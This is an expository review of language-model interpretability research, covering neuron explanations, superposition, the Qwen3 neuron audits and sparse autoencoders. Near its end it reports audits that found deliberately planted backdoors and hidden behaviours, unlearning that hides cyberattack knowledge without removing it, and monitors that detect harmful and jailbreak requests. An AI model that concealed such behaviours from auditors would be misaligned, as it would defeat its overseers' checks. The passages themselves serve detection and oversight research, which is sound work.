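In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT. They ran sentences from four datasets through the model: Wikipedia articles, books, Quora questions, and questions paired with passages that might answer them. For each unit they studied, they looked for a pattern in the sentences that activated it most. They often found one, but the same unit's top sentences in another dataset tended to follow a different pattern. A researcher who used only one dataset could therefore have confidently mislabeled the unit.

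Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors and the narrowness of the datasets. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences that lie furthest out in almost any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction has no particular meaning. Each dataset contains only certain kinds of sentence, so the cluster that lies furthest out in a given direction differs between datasets. Similarly, the most easterly towns in Spain are all on Menorca and the most easterly towns in Italy are all in Apulia, although east does not represent either place.

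An analysis can find a neat pattern even when there is nothing to find. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that apparently responded to their emotions, because it didn't correct for testing so many places. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several interpretability methods similarly give plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A convincing description of a neuron is therefore weak evidence unless the same procedure fails to produce equally convincing descriptions for a random network.

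Prediction is a stricter test, and in 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated it:

1. They showed GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activity marked beside each token, and asked for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. They gave GPT-4 only the explanation and had it guess the neuron's activity on each token of other passages.
3. They scored the explanation by the correlation between the guesses and the real activity.

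They did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. About 1.7 percent of the neurons scored above 0.7, which roughly means the explanation accounted for half the variation in the neuron's activity (0.7² = 0.49). Cammarata calls this the project's most generous measure, and it included passages that strongly activated the neuron. On randomly chosen passages alone, only about 0.2 percent of neurons scored above 0.7.

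A neuron can score low even if it responds to a clear pattern, because GPT-4 may have missed the pattern, or found it and then guessed the activity badly. Explanations written by people also scored poorly, which suggests that GPT-4's explanations weren't the only problem, but GPT-4 did the guessing for those too. Anthropic researchers got a similar result that year without having a model guess the activity. They rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

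Also in 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether locating a fact in a model helps to change it. They studied whole MLP layers, not single neurons, but their question applies to both. The usual way to locate a fact is causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Researchers give a model the words "The Space Needle is in the city of" and add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so that it no longer answers "Seattle". They then restore the original activity at one layer and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. The layers with the largest recovery seem to hold the fact, so they should also be the best place to edit it.

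Hase and colleagues found that the success of an edit in the model GPT-J depended heavily on which layer they edited. Once they knew the layer, the causal tracing result for a particular fact added almost nothing to their prediction of whether the edit would work. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports the same general problem, and adds that models sometimes contain several independent groups of components that do exactly the same thing. Every layer also adds to the same residual stream, so a later layer can overwrite what an earlier one contributed. Causal tracing can therefore correctly identify a layer that carries a fact and still be a poor guide to editing, because editing many other layers could also change the answer.

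### Three features in two dimensions

By then many researchers attributed the difficulty of interpreting neurons to superposition. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains that if each neuron stood for one concept, a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving concepts overlapping directions.

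The smallest example has three features and a layer of only two numbers. Two features could have an axis each, but three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular. A network can instead point them as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees to one another:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−½, √3/2), v₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here every pair has a dot product of −½. For instance, v₂ · v₃ = ¼ − ¾ = −½.

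Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the strengths of the three features, each between 0 and 1. The layer stores the sum

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃

and a later layer reads the first feature back by taking the dot product of h with v₁:

v₁ · h = x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU then replaces negative readings with zero, which removes some of the interference but not all of it:

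| Features that are fully active | Readings for features 1, 2 and 3 | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature comes back perfectly. Two come back at half strength, and three cancel each other out completely.

How well this works depends on how often the features occur together. The overlapping arrangement gives a wrong reading when at least two features are active. If each is active with probability p, independently of the others, this happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. The alternative is to store two features perfectly and drop the third, which gives a wrong reading whenever the third is active, with probability p. When p is one half, both arrangements have an error rate of 50 percent. When p is 1 percent, the overlapping arrangement's error rate is about 0.03 percent, compared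 with 1 percent for the alternative. Superposition is therefore useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

The drawback is that the individual numbers become hard to interpret. The first number in h is x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃, so the first feature raises it and the other two lower it. Someone who studied that number alone would see a polysemantic neuron, even though the network can recover each feature well when the others are absent.

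A wide layer can hold far more nearly perpendicular features than it has dimensions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Interference from many features partly cancels, so it grows roughly as the square root of their number. With 40 fully active features it is about √40/64, or 0.1. With 1,000 it is about 0.5, which is large enough to make many readings useless.

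In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress and recover features. The researchers invented the features, so they could set how rare and how important each one was. When features were common, the networks stored the most important ones and dropped the rest. When features were rare, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions, often in regular shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. The team also trained a small network that calculated with features in superposition.

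These toy models showed that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that superposition can make neurons polysemantic. They are only suggestive evidence that superposition is why neurons in real models are hard to interpret, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare with its neurons. A neuron that responds to three seemingly unrelated things may represent three features, or one feature that nobody has named yet. Neuroscientists have to consider the same possibility when they see mixed selectivity.

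The toy models also assume that a feature is a direction and that its strength is the distance along that direction. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that makes a language model do four different tasks when he adds it at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each produce one task, while their sum produces an unrelated third. Because he trained the vectors to have these effects, a model's ordinary features may fit the assumption better. But his results show that later layers can respond to a long vector and a short one in the same direction as if they were different features, which never happens in the triangle above.

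### Neurons as steps in a circuit

In November 2025 Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, challenged the view that neurons are too tangled to use. Earlier studies had found that circuits made of neurons needed many more parts than circuits made of learned features. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that this was largely because those studies had measured the MLP's output instead of the neurons themselves. The output is the sum of the vectors that all the MLP's neurons add to the residual stream. Each vector spans the full width of the stream, so one active neuron changes almost every number in the output. A computation that uses three neurons can therefore seem to involve thousands of parts.

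Arora and colleagues measured the activity of neurons right after the nonlinear function and used a better estimate of how much each one affects the answer. Their circuits were as small as those built from learned features and reproduced the model's behaviour equally well. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. When the model had to identify a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons carried out recognizable steps, and changing their activity changed the answer. This is evidence that neurons can help explain behaviour, at least in tasks where a researcher can state the steps in advance.

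OpenAI researchers took a less hopeful view of ordinary neurons at around the same time. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models with nearly all weights set to zero, so that each neuron has few connections and the circuits are much simpler. They also warn that a circuit built from learned features may partly reflect researchers' choice of features. This worry applies less to Arora's circuits, because finding the neurons doesn't require training a second network.

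At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what excites it. In most recent language models, the activity of an MLP neuron is

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the vector the MLP reads from the residual stream, and g and u are directions fixed by training. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor acts as a gate. If it is open, the second factor sets the size and sign of the activity, and the neuron adds a × w to the stream, where w is a fixed vector of its own. A strongly negative activity therefore adds −w, and can do a different job from a strongly positive one.

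One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct shows why a neuron's effect on the output matters. It fires on two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John's). In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", but an automated description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

Using this kind of analysis, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. This is a weaker claim than that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning, because a neuron could add one concept in one case and an unrelated concept in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. As earlier researchers had said, facts involved many neurons, and making the model get a fact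 wrong usually required changing many of them. But these neurons mostly represented things related to the fact, so a researcher could still trace how the model arrived at it.

It is even possible to find some neurons' roles without collecting the passages that excite them. Attention heads give each earlier token a weight, computed as

e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

where sᵢ is the head's score for token i. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied heads in the first layer of GPT2-Small that spread their attention over many tokens. For these heads, the sum in the denominator stays nearly constant across texts of a similar kind. Once it is treated as a constant, each token adds a fixed amount to the head's output, and the output becomes a simple weighted sum of the surrounding words. Gibson estimated the constant from a single text and then used the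 weights to find hundreds of neurons that respond to what kind of text surrounds them. The method relies on having only one layer to trace, but it avoids the trap that Bolukbasi and colleagues described, because the choice of dataset hardly matters.

### Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the October 2026 essay that also describes his retraining of InceptionV1, Cammarata made a much broader claim about neurons. He and his colleagues at Goodfire had audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters. They judged each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling these its two "poles". They estimate that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 percent have two related jobs. They do not yet understand another 2 to 4 percent. They report similar results in other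 models, including the far larger Kimi K3.

The percentages depend on what counts as one function, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A rater who ignores the weaker responses would count one function for each neuron, but a rater who includes them could count one broad function or several narrow ones for the Titanic neuron. Raters also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two.

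The tools were also wrong in the other direction. Some of the Titanic neuron's supposedly unrelated activity came just before the word "boat", because the neuron was helping to predict that word. The tool used only the preceding text, so it missed the connection. Cammarata puts the share of neurons without an arbitrary mixture at closer to 97 percent, based on smaller samples that the team examined closely, considering only strong activity. He calls the audits preliminary and says he included a number mainly because early readers of the essay felt lost without one.

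A generous rater can find a connection between many pairs of things. Another of Cammarata's example neurons first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This progression makes sense to someone who has watched it happen. A rater who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two unrelated jobs where a rater who knew the theory might count one.

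The 90 percent isn't directly comparable with the 1.7 percent from 2023, because the two studies measured different things in different models. In 2023 a neuron passed only if a short explanation predicted its activity fairly accurately, token by token, whereas in the audit a pole passed if its activity seemed to have one main function. Much of the difference could disappear if someone applied the same test to both models. A good audit would also use raters who don't know the theory, and would include random directions that they should reject.

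### Keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons

Cammarata and his colleagues published more detailed experiments the following month. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert in each layer that handles every token.

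For each token, the experts that the router picks in a layer have 4,096 neurons between them. In every layer, Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activity, positive or negative, and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, which is higher when it gives less probability to the tokens that actually come next, rose by 2.9 percent. A loss of 2, for example, would have risen to 2.058, and the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from about 13.5 percent to 12.8 percent.

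People can describe a neuron's strong activity, but a label based on it would miss most of the neuron's effect if that effect came from weak responses. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activity is in the top or bottom 3 percent of their range. In InceptionV1's curve detector, by contrast, weak responses made up much of the output. A small average loss can also hide a large failure on a few unusual tokens, much as an image classifier's overall accuracy can hide its failure on one category.

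The team then asked how many different functions each neuron has. For each strong response, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later neurons it affected. They grouped responses into "modes" by how similar these connections were, not by whether the passages that triggered them looked alike. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so they claim less than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests.

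AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied by running experiments on it, and the team tested these descriptions in several ways:

- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model wrote new passages from the description, and some excited the neuron more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.
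- A model used the description to simulate the neuron's activity, token by token, where it was strong. The team switched off the real neuron and put in the simulated activity. This undid 73 percent of the damage that they thought such a replacement could undo.

The first test is fairly easy. Random text is rarely about Colorado, so even a vague description such as "places in America" would often lead to the right answer. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would make a harder test and show whether the neuron responds to Colorado or to western states. If a passage written to fit the description activates the neuron, the description names something the neuron responds to, but the neuron may respond to other things too.

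The simulation is the best evidence because it connects the description to the rest of the model. A description could name the right topic and still fail if it got the timing or strength of the activity wrong. However, the 73 percent figure covers only strong activity and one neuron at a time. Replacing thousands of neurons with their descriptions would be closer to what people mean by understanding a model, but errors that are harmless in one neuron might then add up.

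### The same test on 23 models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the research group inneratom-ai extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The group also reversed the test by fixing the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 percent and measuring how many neurons each model needed to stay within it.

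Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed for each token rose about twentyfold. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, which use their whole MLP for every token:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
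|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The group also corrected the original figure of 7.8 percent. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert alone, and its 512 neurons were active too, so the model kept 320 + 512 = 832 out of 4,608 neurons, or about 18 percent. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12 percent, which is still sparse.

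The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so if those are mostly punctuation, its neurons will seem to specialize in punctuation partly because they receive little else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't run this test on the model that Goodfire tested. The effect may be smaller there because routing in that model depends less on which token is being processed.

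These results concern how many neuron descriptions someone would need, not whether neurons can be described. If every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a perfect ten-word description, an account of the neurons behind a single token would be almost three million words long. Arora and colleagues needed only about 100 neurons for verb agreement because they were explaining one choice between two words. The loss test covers nearly everything the model predicts about the next token, including spelling, style and topic. Explaining why a model gave a particular answer is usually closer to the verb agreement case, provided the person asking knows which alternative to compare it with.

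### Where superposition might occur

If neurons are mostly readable, superposition may still occur as the toy models suggested, but in a different place from where they led researchers to look. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks language models use superposition to compress features in the residual stream but not in their MLP neurons. She limits the claim to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity does not need to compress features.

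One of her reasons is that the residual stream needs far more compression than a single MLP layer does. In GPT-3, about 4.7 million MLP neurons across 96 layers write to a stream with only 12,288 dimensions. That is 384 neurons per dimension, so they can't each have their own direction. A single MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the pressure to share neurons is much lower.

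Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. In the triangle example, interference is harmless when a ReLU removes it. If the neurons that remove interference also held overlapping features, they would add errors that the next layer would have to handle. She has worked on small models that calculate in superposition, and doubts that the extra error correction would be worthwhile.

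Her last reason comes from VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler pieces, as in the parameter decomposition that Lee Sharkey proposed. VPD found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs were storing many more mechanisms than they have neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons. This inference depends on VPD finding all of the pieces. The count would also be low if VPD missed rare pieces or merged several into one.

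If Linsefors is right, the distinction explains why studies of "neurons" have disagreed so much. The units in the BERT study were positions in the vectors that BERT's layers pass along, which are more like the residual stream than the inside of an MLP. The distinction also explains why Arora found small circuits using the neurons' activity but not using the MLP's output. It doesn't explain the poor scores in 2023, because Bills and Anthropic's researchers both studied MLP neurons. Those studies used older or smaller models and weaker tools, and Bills's applied a strict standard for prediction.

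### From neurons to behaviour

Cammarata's essay drew objections before Goodfire published the detailed experiments. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, summarizes MIT Technology Review's report on the reaction. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the leading models, thought it gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it greatly changed the prospects for interpretability. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

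Tigges and colleagues have since answered part of Potts's objection with experiments that could have failed. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more descriptions. His figure concerns how much of a model's processing people can follow, while Cammarata's 90 percent concerns whether its parts have recognizable jobs. Both can be roughly right, because people can know what nearly every part does without understanding how the parts work together.

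Practical tests are a better guide to whether neurons explain behaviour. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well for steering the model as vectors trained for that purpose.

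The more distinctive use was to examine how further training had changed a model. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in altered models with the same neurons in the originals. Researchers had deliberately given some of the altered models hidden behaviours, such as a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a secret trigger. The neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also studied models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and the neurons helped show how.

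The choice of text could still mislead people, as it did with BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions would still be accurate on unusual inputs, including gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. People want interpretability most when a model does something unexpected. Ordinary text contains few such cases, so a description that works on 10 billion tokens of it may still fail on them.

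testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard: an explanation should tell people more about what the model will do than they could learn by reading the prompt. A neuron that fires on text about Colorado doesn't meet it, however accurate its description, because anyone can see that the text is about Colorado. A neuron that reveals a backdoor does, since the ordinary prompts an auditor would try give no sign that the backdoor is there.

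## Sparse dictionaries, from natural images to language models

Most researchers who wanted a better unit of analysis than the neuron trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though some later went back to neurons. Few methods for studying language models come so directly from vision research. Bruno Olshausen and David Field published the central idea in 1996 to explain why simple cells in V1 respond to edges. If an origin in vision research makes a method fit language poorly, SAEs should be a clear example.

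### Edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated a small patch of a photograph as a sum of simpler images:

I(x, y) ≈ Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at (x, y), φᵢ is a pattern the size of the patch, and aᵢ is the amount of that pattern in this patch. People now call the set of patterns a dictionary. It stays the same for every patch, and only the amounts change.

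Many different dictionaries can reproduce a patch, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Principal components analysis, a standard technique, chooses perpendicular patterns that capture as much of the variation as possible. On photographs, its patterns spread over the whole patch, and most look nothing like receptive fields. It uses only how pairs of pixels vary together, but an edge involves a whole line of pixels. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, argue that many of the important regularities in natural images likewise involve more than two pixels at once.

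They looked instead for the dictionary that could describe each patch with as few patterns as possible. Their program minimized

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, summed over the pixels. The second is a penalty for using the patterns, weighted by λ. Three versions of S, including the plain absolute value |x|, gave similar results. The constant σ only sets the scale.

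The training data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. The dictionary began as 192 random patterns. For each patch, the program found the amounts that minimized E, and after every hundred patches it adjusted the patterns slightly to reduce E further. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns had become small stripes, each at one position, orientation and scale, although the program contained no information about edges or the cortex. The stripes were quite similar to simple cells' receptive fields but somewhat stubbier, averaging 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 2 for the receptive fields.

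Sparsity suits photographs because the world consists mostly of objects with boundaries. An edge in a small patch could have any of hundreds of positions and angles, but the patch usually contains only one or two edges, so a dictionary of edges can describe it briefly. A patch of random pixels has no such short description.

Olshausen and Field also ran two checks that became important again for SAEs. They made artificial patches by adding up a few known patterns, and the program recovered those patterns. They also measured the amounts with the random starting dictionary and found them already fairly sparse, because the penalty pushes amounts towards zero whatever the patterns are. Training increased the kurtosis of the amounts from 7 to 20. Kurtosis is high when most values are near zero and a few are large.

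The result explained the main spatial properties of simple cells but not their sensitivity to the direction of movement, and it didn't explain complex cells or later visual areas. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) then studied dictionaries with more patterns than the input has dimensions. Many combinations of these patterns can reproduce the same patch exactly, and the penalty determines which one is used. SAEs usually have more patterns than input dimensions too.

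### From patches to activity vectors

Olshausen himself helped apply the idea to language models. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen, Olshausen, Yann LeCun and colleagues replaced the image patch with the vector that BERT computes for a word, and labelled each dictionary item by the text that activated it most. One item responded to "left" when it meant "departed" but not when it meant the direction. By BERT's fourth layer, this item alone could identify the verb about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. Another item responded to measurements with a conversion, such as "56 inches (140 cm)", a pattern nobody had thought to look for.

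Two years later, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) described the search for a network's features as equivalent to the problem in Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper. An SAE solves an approximate version of it with two steps and a loss:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zⱼ|

The vector x is the model's activity at one token. The encoder, W_enc, calculates the amount zⱼ of each dictionary item. The decoder, W_dec, multiplies each item's direction by its amount and adds them up to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts both to reduce the average loss over many tokens. Almost every part has a counterpart from 1996:

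| Olshausen and Field | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Image patch, I | Activity vector, x |
| Pattern, φᵢ | Direction of an item, one column of W_dec |
| Amount of a pattern, aᵢ | Activity of an item, zⱼ |
| Squared error over pixels | Squared error over the vector, ‖x − x̂‖² |
| Penalty λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ) | Penalty λ Σ \|zⱼ\| |
| A search for the best amounts for each patch | One pass through the encoder |

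The main difference is in the last row. The 1996 program took many steps to describe each patch, adjusting the contributions of overlapping patterns against one another. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) chose a one-step encoder, partly because it can handle billions of examples. They also worried that a thorough search might recover information that the language model's own layers could not access, since those layers work in a similar way to the encoder.

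To see what the loss rewards, suppose the activity vector is x = (3, 4), the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ = 0.5, and the decoder's bias is zero.

| Amounts, z | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 × 7 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| (0, 0, 5) | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 0, 4.75) | (2.85, 3.8) | 0.0625 | 0.5 × 4.75 = 2.375 | 2.4375 |

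The first two rows are exact, but the one with a single active item has the lower loss. The third row has the lowest loss even though it understates the amount, because its small error adds less to the loss than the reduction in the penalty removes. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the design to deal with side effects of this penalty. TopK, another common design, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the most active items.

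### What the dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and studied a dictionary of 4,096 items most closely. One item responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the item. Arabic script accounted for 98 percent of these tokens when the item's activity was strong and 25 percent when it was weakest. The most similar neuron responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Removing the item's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, so the model's output depended on the direction the SAE had found.

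A member of the team rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median feature scored 12 out of 14, and the median neuron scored 0. Inventors often rate their own methods, but this comparison was at least blind and included weak activity as well as strong. Replacing the MLP's activity with the SAE's reconstruction preserved 79 percent of the MLP's contribution to the model's predictions.

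In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million items on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. One item responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when the researchers held its activation at a high level, the model kept bringing up the bridge. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million items on GPT-4. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released Gemma Scope, a free collection of SAEs for every layer of two of Google's open models, so people outside the large companies could study them.

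### Splitting, absorption and unstable dictionaries

Larger dictionaries divided the items of smaller ones. With 512 items, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 items they found three, and with 16,384 many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The team could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. This division, called feature splitting, can therefore reveal real distinctions. But one of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred items for the word "the" in different contexts, and the method has no rule for where to stop splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that small dictionaries summarize a finer set of true features. Sharkey later listed feature splitting as one of the signs of a crisis.

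A worse problem is feature absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" by (0, 1). Because "short" starts with S, its activity vector is (1, 1). A dictionary with both directions needs two items at strength 1 to reproduce that vector, for a penalty of 2λ. If the item for "short" points along (1, 1) instead, it can reproduce the vector alone at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. This lowers the loss, so the sparsity penalty directly causes the "starts with S" item to stop activating on "short". Someone who used that item to find words starting with S would miss some of them for no visible reason.

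Dictionaries also differ between training runs. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. The typical item's activity had a correlation of 0.72 with that of its closest match in the other model, compared with 0.46 for neurons. In 2025, however, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained large dictionaries on the same activity from Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30 percent of the items recurred when the random start changed. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that good performance does not guarantee that another run will reproduce a dictionary's items.

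Geometry helps explain this. If a model's activity is spread evenly in all directions over a plane, two perpendicular items describe it equally well however the pair is rotated. Each run therefore produces a different pair of items spanning the same plane. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) takes its title from this pattern. A researcher could then rely on a group of items that spans the same space in every run, but would have little reason to name each item.

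Some concepts seem to need a plane rather than a single direction. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several language models place the days of the week around a circle. Each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so "two days after Friday" is two-sevenths of a turn past Friday. Changing the position on the circle changed the models' answers to such questions. A single direction can't capture the circle because different days can have the same position along it. If Monday is at the far right, for example, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal position. An SAE may give each day its own easily labeled item, but the labels leave out the order of the days, which the model uses to calculate. The SAE's dictionary was still useful, since Engels and colleagues found the circle by grouping related items instead of reading them one at a time.

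### Linear probes and representation engineering

The main rivals to SAEs read the population directly. A linear probe gives each activity vector a score,

score = w · x + b

and training chooses w and b so that examples with some property score higher than examples without it. Every number in the vector can contribute, so no neuron or dictionary item has to stand for the property. This is the same kind of readout that neuroscientists use to decode a task variable from prefrontal cortex.

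Representation engineering starts from a contrast between prompts instead of a large labelled collection. In 2023 Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a procedure modelled on brain imaging. They gave a model pairs of prompts that differed in some respect, such as asking for honesty or dishonesty, recorded its activity, and found a direction that separated the two kinds of prompt. In the simplest version, if the average activity is (4, 1) for honest prompts and (2, 2) for dishonest ones, the direction is their difference, (2, −1). New activity of (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, while (1, 3) scores −1. The same direction can steer the model, like the politeness vector from word-vector research.

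Researchers have to decide what to look for before using either method, so neither can find a concept that nobody had in mind. The direction may also separate the examples for the wrong reason. Yun and colleagues had turned to dictionaries partly because probes can only confirm structure that researchers already expect.

### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could compete with probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in requests from the activity of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. Some harmful requests came inside jailbreaks, and some harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test used collections of prompts and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The researchers expected SAEs to do well here because a detector that relies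 on a few meaningful dictionary items should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the final test, meaning that it scored a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one 99.9 percent of the time. Detectors based on a single SAE item couldn't fit even the training examples well. Detectors with about 20 items could, and they also worked on new examples of the same kinds, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the final test. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

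Smith and colleagues also trained probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activity. Using the reconstruction lowered the final test score by 0.048 for the original SAEs, so the probe would misjudge about one pair of requests in 20 instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost some of the information the probe needed, and no choice of items could recover it.

The probe had an advantage because it learned its direction from labelled examples of this task, whereas an SAE has to provide useful directions without knowing the task. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would beat the probe, since harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. The failure still matters, because people who want to monitor a model care about concepts like harmful intent.

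The SAEs were useful in a different way, because they helped the team find flaws in the training data. One of the features that best separated the two sets of training prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences between the sets, which probably also improved the linear probe.

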